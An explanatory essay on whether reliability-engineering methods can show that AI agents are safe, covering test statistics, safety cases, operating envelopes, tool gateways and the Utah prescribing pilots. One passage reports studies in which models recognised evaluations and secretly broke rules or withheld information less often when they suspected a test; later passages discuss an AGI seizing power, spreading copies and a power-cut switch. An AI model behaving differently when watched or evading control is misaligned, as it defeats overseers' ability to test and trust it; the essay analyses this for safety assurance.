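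### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered failure rates like aviation's one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also examined two ways to reduce the testing. Models that track how quickly programmers find and fix bugs still needed far too much of it. Running several independently written programs side by side would work if the programs failed independently, but nobody could confirm that without the testing the method was meant to avoid.

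Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. If an engineer starts with no particular belief about the failure rate, the chance of surviving a further period $s$ after a failure-free period $t$ is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

After three years without a failure, the refund agent would have a 75 percent chance of completing a fourth. A more confident prediction requires good reasons, from outside the test, to believe the agent was reliable to begin with.

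*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

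Waymo has now covered almost that distance. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Injury crashes are common enough that this many miles support a firm comparison, if Waymo's human benchmark is fair.

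The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the average American rate, about three people would die in 270 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's standard. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, was then struck by another vehicle and died. Both deaths count here because the American average includes deaths regardless of who was to blame. With at least two deaths in 270 million miles, the 95 percent upper limit on the death rate is at least 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human average. The fall in injury crashes suggests that Waymo's cars may well have a lower death rate too, but there isn't yet enough data on deaths to confirm it.

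### Calculating failures that nobody has seen

Direct testing would not work for buildings either. To show that a design has a yearly failure probability of one in 100,000, engineers would have to watch 300,000 identical buildings for a year and see no failures. Instead, they calculate the probability using mechanics and measured loads and strengths.

An engineer can estimate a low failure probability from relatively few measurements of strength and load. Take a structural member with a reliability index (β) of 4.26, which corresponds to a failure probability of one in 100,000 if strength and load follow normal distributions. With 100 measurements of each, the engineer knows the scatter of each to within about 14 percent. If both scatters are really 14 percent larger than estimated, β falls to 3.74 and the failure probability rises to about one in 11,000, nine times the estimate. Showing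 even one in 11,000 by direct testing would take about 33,000 failure-free trials, compared with 200 measurements here. But the engineer must assume the shape of the distributions, because the measurements aren't enough to determine it.

Testing an agent doesn't measure its safety margin the way testing a beam does. Engineers can load a beam until it breaks and record how much it carried, but when the refund agent handles a conversation correctly, the result doesn't show how close it came to canceling the wrong trip. There is also no equivalent of mechanics for predicting an agent's behavior. A slightly heavier load produces slightly higher stress in a beam, but Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could turn an agent's success into failure.

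*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) attributes the problem to how machine learning works. Training reduces errors on a set of examples but gives no guarantee for new inputs, and engineers can't find the gaps by inspecting a large network. The report notes that a 5 percent error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test, while critical software must reach failure rates below one in a billion. It calls this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison mixes errors per image with failures per hour, and newer models make fewer errors, but neither point removes a gap of several orders of magnitude.

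### Forecasting rare behaviour

For a language model, the probability of a particular bad response to a request resembles a margin. A researcher can estimate this probability for any request by sampling many responses or from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own outputs. A request with a one in 1,000 chance of a bad response usually looks safe in a single trial, but it is much closer to failure than a request with a one in a billion chance.

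In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a forecasting method on this idea. They estimated the probability of a bad response to each test request. From the highest of these probabilities, they used extreme-value statistics, which engineers also use for snow and floods, to predict how the maximum should grow as the number of requests increases.

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 requests has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a wrong cancellation, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in 1,000 chance. If the trend continues, the riskiest of a million requests will have about a one in ten chance. The operator could then expect a failure before any test has produced one.

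The method predicted several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to 1,000 times as many requests as were tested. At that ratio, a million test requests could support a forecast for a billion, which is nearly three years of traffic for the refund agent.

The forecast is reliable only if the test requests resemble real ones and the trend continues. It also covers only behaviours that someone thought to look for. In a conversation, a wrong cancellation may depend on dozens of outputs and on the customer's replies, so the researcher can't get its probability directly from the model. Estimating a one in 10,000 chance by simulation takes tens of thousands of runs for a single request. Doing this for every request could take more runs than the direct test.

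Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, sampled the inputs most likely to produce a rare output and corrected for the resulting bias. In small models, this worked better than random sampling. The method requires a precise description of the range of inputs, which is easier to write for a laboratory experiment than for requests from an airline's customers.

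### Harder tests and weighted averages

Engineers often speed up testing by making conditions harsher. For example, they may run an electronic part hot and use a known relation between temperature and ageing to work out how long it would last at normal temperatures. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to speed up testing for AI systems: run more tasks, feed in harder or corrupted inputs, or make the surroundings worse, such as by adding tool faults.

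Harsher tests are good at finding weaknesses, but no general formula converts their results into a failure rate for normal use. If an agent fails on 5 percent of deliberately confusing requests, that is weak evidence of how often it fails on ordinary ones.

An operator who knows how often a harsh condition occurs can convert the agent's failure rate under that condition into a rate across all conversations. Suppose the booking system times out in one conversation out of 1,000, and the agent makes no serious error in 3,000 simulated conversations with a timeout. The agent then fails in fewer than one in 1,000 such conversations, so timeouts cause fewer than one serious failure per million conversations overall. Showing this by testing ordinary conversations would have taken 3 million of them.

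The same reasoning can cover everything the agent does. If a share $w_i$ of its work consists of tasks of type $i$, and it fails on those with probability $p_i$, its overall failure probability is

$$P_f = \sum_i w_i\, p_i.$$

Software engineers call the set of shares an operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues adapted this approach to image classifiers and similar systems in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. Their model combines the profile with evidence on whether small changes to an input alter the classifier's answer, so each test also provides evidence about similar inputs. They applied it to simulated underwater vehicles and real ground robots.

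For the refund agent, the gain is largest where the operator restricts its tools. Suppose 1 percent of conversations involve a cancellation request, and the agent has no access to the cancellation tool in the rest. To show fewer than one wrong cancellation in 10 million conversations, the operator needs to show fewer than one wrong cancellation in 100,000 cancellation requests. That takes 300,000 tests instead of 30 million.

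However, the weights must be right, and they are hardest to estimate for the rarest and strangest requests. If an unusual kind of request makes up one conversation in 100,000 and the agent always fails on it, the overall failure rate is at least one in 100,000, however well the agent does on the other tests. It is also unclear whether anyone can list such requests in advance.

### Arguments from the design

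Operators of nuclear plants, railways and aircraft supplement test statistics with an assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how this could work for AI. A case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby also want every case to list the doubts that could defeat it, with each doubt either answered or accepted as a remaining risk.

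Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between what a test measures, such as "the agent passed 10,000 tests", and what the operator wants to know, such as "the agent will rarely cancel the wrong trip". In ordinary software, an established theory often connects the two. Bloomfield and Rushby think AI lacks such theories, so random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) give "very low confidence". In their view, the design around the model has to provide most of the safety.

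A safety case for the refund agent could use the separate check introduced earlier. If the agent attempts wrong actions in at most one task out of 100,000, the check must stop all but one in 3,650 of them. Showing the agent's rate takes 300,000 failure-free tasks, and showing the check's rate takes about 11,000 failure-free challenges. Testing the agent and check together would take 1.1 billion failure-free tasks to show the same overall failure rate.

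But the challenges have to resemble the agent's real mistakes. If the agent makes one mistake per 100,000 tasks, collecting 11,000 real mistakes would take 1.1 billion tasks, so nothing would be saved. The operator can invent wrong actions instead, but the agent may make mistakes that nobody would invent. Its real mistakes may also be the ones most likely to fool the check, for example because the agent and the check rely on the same outdated booking record. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that one can't assume two safeguards fail independently, and Pan and colleagues reject multiplying component reliabilities without evidence of independence.

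The better solution is a check simple enough to analyse. A short program that rejects any refund larger than the fare can be proved correct for every amount. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such a proof stronger in principle than statistical testing, because it covers all conditions as long as its assumptions hold. Their example is a civil nuclear reactor, which can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material. This physical limit is more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely. Similarly, an agent without access to passport numbers can't disclose them.

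This comes closest to what structural engineers do, since it derives a low failure probability from knowledge of how the system works. It covers only failures that someone can define precisely. Software can compare a refund with a fare, but it can't determine whether a customer who wrote "forget the Boston trip" wanted to cancel it. The operator could require the customer to press a confirmation button outside the conversation, so that the software only has to check whether the button was pressed. Some customers would still press it without reading and lose trips they wanted to keep.

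Aviation's record supports the approach but also shows its weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has had an accident because its software failed to match its specification, and they trace modern failures to wrong or incomplete requirements. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers hadn't dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Similarly, a check on the refund agent could work exactly as specified and still fail because a rule was missing.

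### When the evidence expires

A test result describes the version of the system that was tested. Pan and colleagues argue that any change to the model, prompt, tools or rules must be recorded, and that the operator must retest whatever it affects. If an airline's supplier replaces the model every three months, each version handles about 91 million tasks. Even if none of them ends in a serious failure, the operator can show only that the rate of serious failures is below about one in 30 million tasks, or 12 a year. Evidence from earlier versions may still be relevant, but there is no agreed way to decide how much of it applies to a new version. The same problem affects Waymo's mileage record, because the company has updated its software while accumulating those miles.

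Buildings age slowly and in ways that inspectors know how to look for, but an agent's behaviour can change overnight because another company altered a database or an interface. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating tests over time even if the operator has changed nothing.

Records from live use could fill some of the gap, but most don't show how much the systems were used. Public collections of AI incidents describe what went wrong but not how many tasks the systems completed, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Pan and colleagues show why the amount of use matters with reports from companies that tested automated cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies had to report the miles driven as well as disengagements, the occasions when a car left automated mode.

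| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (could be chance) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (could be chance) |

Waymo had the most disengagements and the lowest rate. Pan and colleagues could not distinguish its improvement over time from zero once they allowed for clustering. The monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if disengagements occurred independently. Agent failures may cluster in the same way, for example after a bad update, and an operator that ignores clustering will be too confident in its estimates. Pan and colleagues want operators to log failures with the number of tasks or tool calls and the software version, but they know of no public repository of such logs for agents.

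A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, tested whether OpenAI models would secretly break rules or withhold information. The models did so less often when their reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness was partly why.

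The rule of three assumes that an agent behaves the same way in tests and in use, but a model may be more careful when it recognises a test. Structural reliability has no equivalent problem, because a beam's strength doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching. If a model recognises nine tests out of ten, perhaps only 300 of 3,000 clean results show how it behaves in use, and the operator can't easily tell which ones. Simple mistakes, such as misreading a fare, are probably affected less than deliberate rule-breaking, because a model can't avoid an error it doesn't detect. An operator can make tests harder to recognise by replaying recorded conversations. Reviewing a random sample of live conversations avoids the problem altogether, but any failures it finds will already have affected real customers.

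## Can an agent's operating conditions be defined in advance?

An operator can decide in advance what an agent may do and how much it may lose, and ordinary software can enforce both limits. Defining what people will ask of the agent is much harder. Makers of automated vehicles have the most practice at defining operating conditions, but even their lists of roads and weather can miss conditions that affect the software.

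### Operational design domains

The operational design domain of an automated vehicle is the set of conditions in which its maker designed it to drive itself. SAE International, an engineering society, defines the term in its standard J3016 and mentions limits on weather, geography, time of day and type of road. A maker might restrict a highway driving system to divided roads in daylight, without snow, at up to 65 miles per hour.

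*Defining the operating environment* (Hawkins) derives the limits of a self-driving vehicle's operating domain from the vehicle's own weaknesses in perception and driving. If low sun blinds the cameras, the description of the domain must cover lighting. Ice lengthens the stopping distance, so the description must also cover the road surface. The maker then has to show that the vehicle is safe within the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and can then reach a safe state, for instance by handing control to a driver. If the evidence of safety is too weak, the maker narrows the domain.

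Published checklists help makers avoid leaving out conditions. The one from the US road safety regulator draws on more than 50 sources. Another, from the University of Waterloo, divides the world into road structure, road users, animals, other obstacles and environmental conditions, and subdivides each. Its entries for the atmosphere include temperature, visibility, wind, clouds and precipitation. A third checklist covers things a human driver would seldom think to mention, such as how recent the map data are and how often the vehicle will meet a toll booth or a police stop.

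None of these lists is guaranteed to be complete, and a very detailed one becomes unmanageable. Hawkins suggests starting with broad categories, adding detail where it turns out to affect the vehicle, and revising the domain for as long as the vehicle is in service. Structural engineers have an easier task because they already know that snow matters and can look up the snow load for Baltimore.

### Extending the idea to general AI systems

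*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed operational design domains for AI systems of every kind. Khlaaf argued that most audits examined a model's general properties without considering where people would use it. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for such an audit to assess its safety. Aviation regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements, and Khlaaf similarly proposed a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model.

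The proposal describes each use under five headings. The right-hand column applies them to the refund agent.

| Heading | What it covers | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use | Customer service for an airline |
| Users and agents | Everyone who builds, runs, supervises or is affected by the system | Passengers, the staff who take over difficult cases, the model's developer |
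| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise | Chat window, booking database, refund tool |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that may suffer more of the harm | Passengers who write in a second language or have a disability |
| Assets | What someone could lose | Money, personal data, staff time |

Assessors list the hazards that each combination of these headings could produce. For the refund agent, they might combine a chat window with a passenger writing in a second language and note that the agent could mistake a question about canceling for a request to cancel. They rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, add safeguards, and repeat the process until they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

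This should find hazards that a general audit would miss, but their likelihoods have to come from elsewhere. Khlaaf treats estimating them as an open problem, because developers design how a model learns and can't tell from that design what it has learned. The headings also describe a setting without defining its limits. An assessor can use "airline customer service" to decide where to look for hazards, but software can't use the phrase to check whether a particular message is inside the envelope.

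### Human categories and the model's own

Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, question whether such descriptions use the right categories. They usually do for a physical component, which engineers build to work within a range of temperatures, and a thermometer shows when it leaves that range. A human operator also understands the surroundings roughly as the designers did.

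A machine-learning component processes arrays of numbers, and the conditions in which it works may not match human categories such as rain or city streets. Ryan and McDermid show a photograph of a building with street art, which an image-recognition model labelled as a bus. A domain defined by road type and weather would not have excluded that building. They also cite the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in which an automated driving system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost information about the pedestrian's path. Conversely, fog may be a bigger problem for human drivers than for a particular model.

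Ryan and McDermid think a more detailed human description, or more training data, would at best "plug a few more holes", and might give engineers false confidence. They would use the human description to build the system, then probe the trained model to find where it works. Engineers could cover the gaps with other safeguards, and would retrain the model only if a gap was dangerous and no other safeguard would cover it.

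They are unsure whether this is feasible. Someone would have to translate a model's internal patterns into terms a safety engineer can use, and retraining may move the boundaries, so the work would have to be repeated after each substantial update. Their objection holds even without a remedy, because a vehicle can be inside its written domain but outside the conditions its software can handle.

### Why language-model agents are harder

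Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that the classical definition of reliability, the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, doesn't transfer directly to AI agents. The definition assumes a clear notion of failure, a known operational profile and bounded operating conditions, and agents so far have none of these. Their operational profile is open-ended, so there is no fixed mix of demands over which to average a failure rate.

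Rabanser and colleagues still expect agents to need formal envelopes like those in aviation. They argue that measurement can begin before the definitions are settled, as it did in software engineering, where people counted defects long before they had mature theories of failure rates. The refund agent is an easier case than most, but it still presents several difficulties.

An engineer can describe the load on a floor in kilonewtons per square metre, but customers can type anything to an AI agent. There are $10^{200}$ possible 50-word messages drawn from 10,000 common words. Most are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are too many to test.

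If the airline limited the agent to easy requests, it would still be relying on a human idea of what is easy. A clerk who can rebook a family across three airlines can be trusted to read a date. A language model's abilities are less even and depend partly on wording, as the tests with reworded instructions showed, so the same inference is unsafe. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate this with a booking agent that understands "departing Friday morning" but books the wrong flight for "leaving on Friday AM".

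An operator can exclude a weakness from the envelope only if the agent consistently fails on the same kind of request. Suppose an airline has two agents that each succeed on 90 percent of requests. One always fails on group bookings, so the airline can send those to its staff. The other fails on different requests each time, which leaves the airline with no kind of request to exclude. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would not distinguish the two agents.

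Some customers will also search for the input that makes the agent perform worst. Engineers can treat wind as random and estimate its extremes from weather records because, although the force on a flexible building depends partly on how the building moves, storms don't adapt to exploit a building's weak points. Suppose that one ordinary conversation in 10 million contains wording that makes the refund agent pay out money it shouldn't. At a million conversations a day, this happens about once every ten days. If somebody discovers the wording and posts it online, a thousand people may use it in one day. The failure rate would then be 10,000 times higher, although neither the agent nor the set of inputs it fails on has changed.

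An agent's tools can change too. Most models can handle changed data formats. But a new tool or a wider permission changes how much damage a mistake can do, so the operator then needs a new design envelope.

### Inputs, actions and losses

An operator can make the problem more manageable by writing separate envelopes for inputs, actions and losses. The input envelope describes the requests and circumstances the agent is meant to handle. The action envelope lists what the agent may do. The loss envelope sets how much harm can accumulate before something stops the agent. For the refund agent, they might contain conditions like these.

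| Envelope | Condition | Can ordinary software enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The customer has logged in | Yes |
| Inputs | The request is about a booking | Only roughly, because someone or something must interpret the text |
| Inputs | The customer is telling the truth | No |
| Actions | Each booking gets at most one refund, no larger than the fare | Yes |
| Actions | The agent cancels only trips that the customer wants canceled | No, although software can require a confirmation |
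| Losses | Refunds total no more than a million dollars a day | Yes |
| Losses | Nobody misses a funeral because of a wrong cancellation | No |

Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* explains how to enforce limits on an agent's actions. Brooker works at Amazon Web Services and the post describes an Amazon product, but other companies could build the same thing. The agent runs in a closed environment from which it can reach only one gateway, where ordinary software checks every tool call against written rules. Brooker's sample rule lets a refund agent use the refund tool only for amounts under $500. The gateway would reject a request for $5,000 whatever had caused it, even if an attacker had tricked the agent into making it.

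The operator doesn't have to predict the model's behaviour for the gateway to work. Brooker argues that attempts to control an agent from within, such as careful prompting, face a trade-off between flexibility and predictability. The gateway leaves the model free to decide how to conduct a conversation and restricts only the effects it can have.

The rules have to cover every tool that can cause the same loss. A cap on refunds does little if the agent can also send customers travel certificates of any value, and the simulated airline agent has a certificate tool.

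A cap on each refund doesn't cap the total. If 1 percent of a million daily tasks end in a refund of just under 500 dollars, the airline pays out almost 5 million dollars a day. If it normally refunds 600,000 dollars a day and sets a daily limit of a million, it knows the most it can lose through wrong refunds in a day without estimating any failure probability. But after a snowstorm that grounds hundreds of flights, legitimate refunds could reach a million dollars by noon, and the agent would stop paying just when customers needed it most, so someone must have the authority to raise the limit.

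None of these rules can keep out dishonest requests. A customer who invents a death in the family to get a 300-dollar bereavement refund passes every check, because the amount is allowed and the database doesn't record deaths. The airline could ask for a death certificate for its staff to examine, but some people would forge one. It could also accept some fraud and rely on the daily limit to contain it.

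Limits of this kind suit money because amounts can be added together. To protect personal data, the operator can restrict each conversation to the logged-in customer's record. For wrong cancellations, it can limit how many trips the agent cancels in an hour. That would contain the damage from a faulty update, but it would not protect the first passenger whose trip was wrongly cancelled.

### Contracts between layers

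Engineers sometimes write a contract for each part of a system, stating what conditions they assume around the part and what it is guaranteed to do if those conditions hold. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language-model agents and attaches a probability to each guarantee.

In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed, and leave people alone during rest periods. A language model turns this into a plan, which passes through three layers of checks:

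1. The user layer compares the plan with the request and the rules before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that omits the water or takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on.
2. The operational layer compares the current surroundings with the operational design domain. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the layer blocks that visit. A corridor is dim but still within the domain, so the robot may use it at limited speed.
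3. The functional layer controls the robot as it moves. It stops the robot when a resident enters the corridor and limits the force of its arm.

Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check could replace the three, because the information they need arrives at different times. For example, nobody can tell from the caregiver's instructions whether a resident will step into the corridor.

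The operational layer also sets an autonomy envelope, which consists of the agent's level of autonomy, its permitted actions and tools, and how long it may run before the next checkpoint. The layer can therefore restrict an agent without stopping it. For example, if the airline's fare data were an hour out of date, the refund agent might still be allowed to answer baggage questions but not to issue refunds.

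If the three layers keep their guarantees with probabilities $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$, the chance that all of them do so is

$$P(\text{safe}) \ge p_U + p_O + p_F - 2.$$

If each layer works with probability 0.999, the system is safe in at least 99.7 percent of cases, even if failures in different layers are related. Each layer checks something the others can't, so a stronger layer can't make up for a weak one. To show by this formula that the refund agent meets its target of 3 serious failures in a billion tasks, the operator would have to show that the layers' failure probabilities add up to no more than 3 in a billion. The contracts identify the missing evidence, but they don't make such small probabilities easier to show.

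Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities well. Each step in an agent's run depends on earlier ones, so standard statistical bounds don't apply. The operator must also estimate everything again after replacing the model. Another problem is that, in a traditional contract, a broken assumption voids the guarantee completely. The researchers would prefer the guarantee to weaken in proportion to the violation. This is possible for speeds and forces, because engineers can measure how far a value exceeds the limit. For a language model, it requires a measure of distance between meanings, and nobody has a suitable one. Counting the words that differ wouldn't work, because "cancel it" and "don't cancel it" differ by one word but have opposite meanings.

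The claim that three layers are required fits robots better than it fits the refund agent, which has no arm or wheels to control. An airline would probably merge the last two layers into one check of the database and the rules at each tool call. But some conditions, such as whether a seat is still free, can be checked only when the agent acts.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing narrow design envelopes on patients. An AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments there without an office visit, in a pilot that runs until October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

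The design includes all three kinds of limit. The system limits its inputs by accepting only adults without severe acne, and it works from facial photographs and structured clinical data. Its only actions are choices among treatment pathways approved in advance, so it can't improvise a prescription. The possible loss is limited because the pathways contain only topical drugs, which generally do less harm than pills when wrongly prescribed. Physicians also review the prescriptions, though less closely as the pilot goes on.

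| Stage | Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a sample every week |

Nolla's envelope has legal force. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state relaxes its rules only for the services described in Nolla's proposal, and all parties must sign any change to that proposal. Nolla therefore can't start prescribing pills just because a software update makes it possible, whereas an airline could give its refund agent a new tool in an afternoon.

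Parts of the boundary still depend on judgment. Software can check a date of birth, but a person or a model has to decide whether the acne in a photograph is severe. A patient may also forget to mention an allergy.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases. Some of the disagreements may have been between two reasonable treatments. At that rate, a physician would object to at most about four of the first 100 prescriptions, before any reached a patient. In the next stage, up to 20 of 500 would reach patients before the physician objected. By the rule of three, no serious errors in 100 patients would indicate an error rate below 3 percent, and none in 600 would indicate one below 0.5 percent. That evidence may be enough for acne cream but would be far too little for a drug that can kill.

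A list of drugs can miss changes in the patient, as an older Utah pilot illustrates. The company Doctronic uses AI to help renew existing prescriptions. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reports that in November a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request. In April the state's medical licensing board had recommended suspending the program, on the grounds that a renewal requires a new clinical assessment. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, points out that a patient's laboratory results may have changed in a way that calls for a different dose. The drug would still be on the list and the prescription would still be valid, but the circumstances in which a doctor wrote it would have changed. Software could detect this only if the record contained recent results.

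Utah has also begun to define what counts as supervision. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that the state published in November. Under the draft, meaningful review requires a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, with the ability to change or reject it. Review doesn't count if it covers only a sample, happens afterwards, or is done by a clinician with too many outputs to judge each one. By this standard, only the first stage of Nolla's pilot has meaningful review. Systems without such review could operate only under a special agreement with the state.

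The draft would also require hospitals to record, for each AI tool, which version is running, which patients it is for, who may act on its output and when a clinician must review it. This record would be close to a written design envelope.

### Can a more capable agent have a specification?

Nolla's system can have a detailed specification because its task is narrow. AI researchers disagree about whether the same approach could work for far more capable systems. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued on Twitter in 2021 and 2022 that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering professions. He pictured hundreds of pages setting out "specific behaviors and acceptable error tolerances" for each area of use.

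Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, replies that nobody could write such a document for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds the most capable people. Byrnes, a safety researcher, used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and part of a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. Those engineers knew exactly what each device had to do. A sensor, for example, had to report a measurement every so many milliseconds, with noise and drift below stated limits, in a stated environment. They also understood their devices well enough to predict test results, so a surprising measurement would show them what they had overlooked.

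Byrnes then imagines an AGI that does what Jeff Bezos did and builds an innovative company. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had thought of one. The AGI would be valuable because it could do things no one had imagined, which is also why no one could write down in advance what it should do.

Byrnes still considers the engineers' practices a bare minimum. An AGI would have to behave well the first time it had a chance to seize power, just as the probe's sensor had to work the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere. Byrnes suspects that a useful specification would concern an AGI's motives more than its individual actions, but doesn't know how anyone would write or test it.

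Several readers of the post thought engineering methods could achieve more than this, and one proposed aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks. Byrnes compares the idea to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. The car might be 99.99 percent reliable there and useless at high speed in cold rain. Byrnes argues that engineers can extrapolate across such a distribution shift only if they deeply understand the system. On this view, language models can be reliable in familiar situations but are not robust in strange ones, and nobody has yet made one that resists every attempt to break its rules. Gradual progress wouldn't help either, because no safe test can reproduce a world with millions of AGIs in it.

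An airline can keep its agent close to the controlled conditions of an indoor track by withholding tools, so the objection applies less to an agent that handles refunds than to one that runs a company. But companies do face pressure to loosen such limits. Another reader, who had worked on large cloud systems, observed that beyond about 99.9 percent, each gain in reliability takes more money and forces engineers to leave out features that are too complicated to prove correct. A competitor that keeps those features may win the customers.

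Another reply is to specify only what an AGI must not do, as the law does for people. Byrnes answers that a capable AGI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions that it followed to the letter. If it followed the spirit of the list, a 300-page list would add nothing to the rule "Don't do bad things." Nobody knows how to build an AGI that reliably does either. One reader recommended the methods of Nancy Leveson, an expert on industrial accidents. Engineers using these methods name an unwanted outcome and design the system to avoid states where it could happen. To protect a device from lightning, for example, they would treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a forbidden state.

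The reply works well where people can recognise the forbidden state, such as a refund larger than the fare. Byrnes's objection is much stronger for an AGI that invents new technologies, because the dangerous states might involve things that don't exist yet.

Engineers could also limit resources they can already measure, such as the computing power or electricity available to an AGI. The reader who suggested this also proposed a switch, isolated from any network, that would cut power to the AGI's data center. Such a switch is simple enough for ordinary reliability engineering, and like the airline's daily refund limit, it doesn't require anyone to predict what the system will do. But limiting a resource limits harm only if doing more harm requires more of that resource. A refund limit caps what the airline can lose through refunds, but an AGI might do great harm with little electricity. The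 switch also wouldn't stop copies running elsewhere, and the scenario that worries Byrnes includes AGIs spreading around the world on their own.

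## What happens when conditions go beyond the envelope?

Structural engineers assume that some buildings will eventually face loads they weren't designed for, so they try to make buildings fail slowly and in one place. Similarly, an agent's operator can try to detect that conditions have changed, move the agent to a safe state, and limit the damage in the meantime. Waymo's cars and an OpenAI research model both left their intended conditions in 2026, and in at least one case a step other than detection failed.

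### Bending before breaking

A ductile material stretches or bends a long way before it breaks, while a brittle one snaps. An overloaded steel beam sags visibly, so people have time to leave and some of the load can shift to neighbouring beams. JCSS recommends higher reliability for members that would collapse without warning, because a warning gives people a chance to prevent the worst consequences. Engineers can also make a brittle material behave more like a ductile one. Concrete cracks easily when stretched, so designers embed steel bars in it, using few enough that the steel yields before the concrete crushes.

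Ductility also affects how much a structure gains from redundancy, which means having other members that can take over when one fails. Beck, Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dependency Between Optimal Redundancy and Optimal Inspection of Structural Systems*, analyse a load that hangs from several parallel bars. A ductile bar keeps pulling at full strength after it yields, so the strength of the system is the sum of the bars' strengths. A brittle bar drops out when it reaches its limit, and the others must carry its share. With $n$ brittle bars, the strength of the system is

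$$R_{\text{sys}} = \max_{i}\,(n-i+1)\,R_{(i)},$$

where $R_{(i)}$ is the strength of the $i$-th weakest bar.

Suppose four bars can carry 8, 10, 11 and 13 tonnes. Together they hold 42 tonnes if they are ductile but only 32 if they are brittle, because at 32 tonnes each bar carries 8, the weakest one snaps and the rest follow. Suppose a truck then knocks out the 10-tonne bar while the load is 28 tonnes. The remaining bars survive if they are ductile, because they can still hold 32 tonnes, but collapse if they are brittle, because they can hold only 24.

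Beck and colleagues model a structure that first loses a member to a shock, such as an abnormal load or a gross error that inspectors missed. The danger depends partly on how long the damage goes unnoticed. If a structure loses a member once in 100 years on average and inspectors come every two years, the damage lasts about a year on average, so the structure is weakened 1 percent of the time. Yearly inspections would reduce that to 0.5 percent.

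### Ronan Point

On 16 May 1968 a tenant on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a new 22-storey apartment block in east London, struck a match to light her stove. The match ignited gas that had leaked into the apartment, and the explosion blew out wall panels that held up the floors above. Those floors fell, and their weight brought down one corner of the building almost to the ground. Four people died, though the tenant survived.

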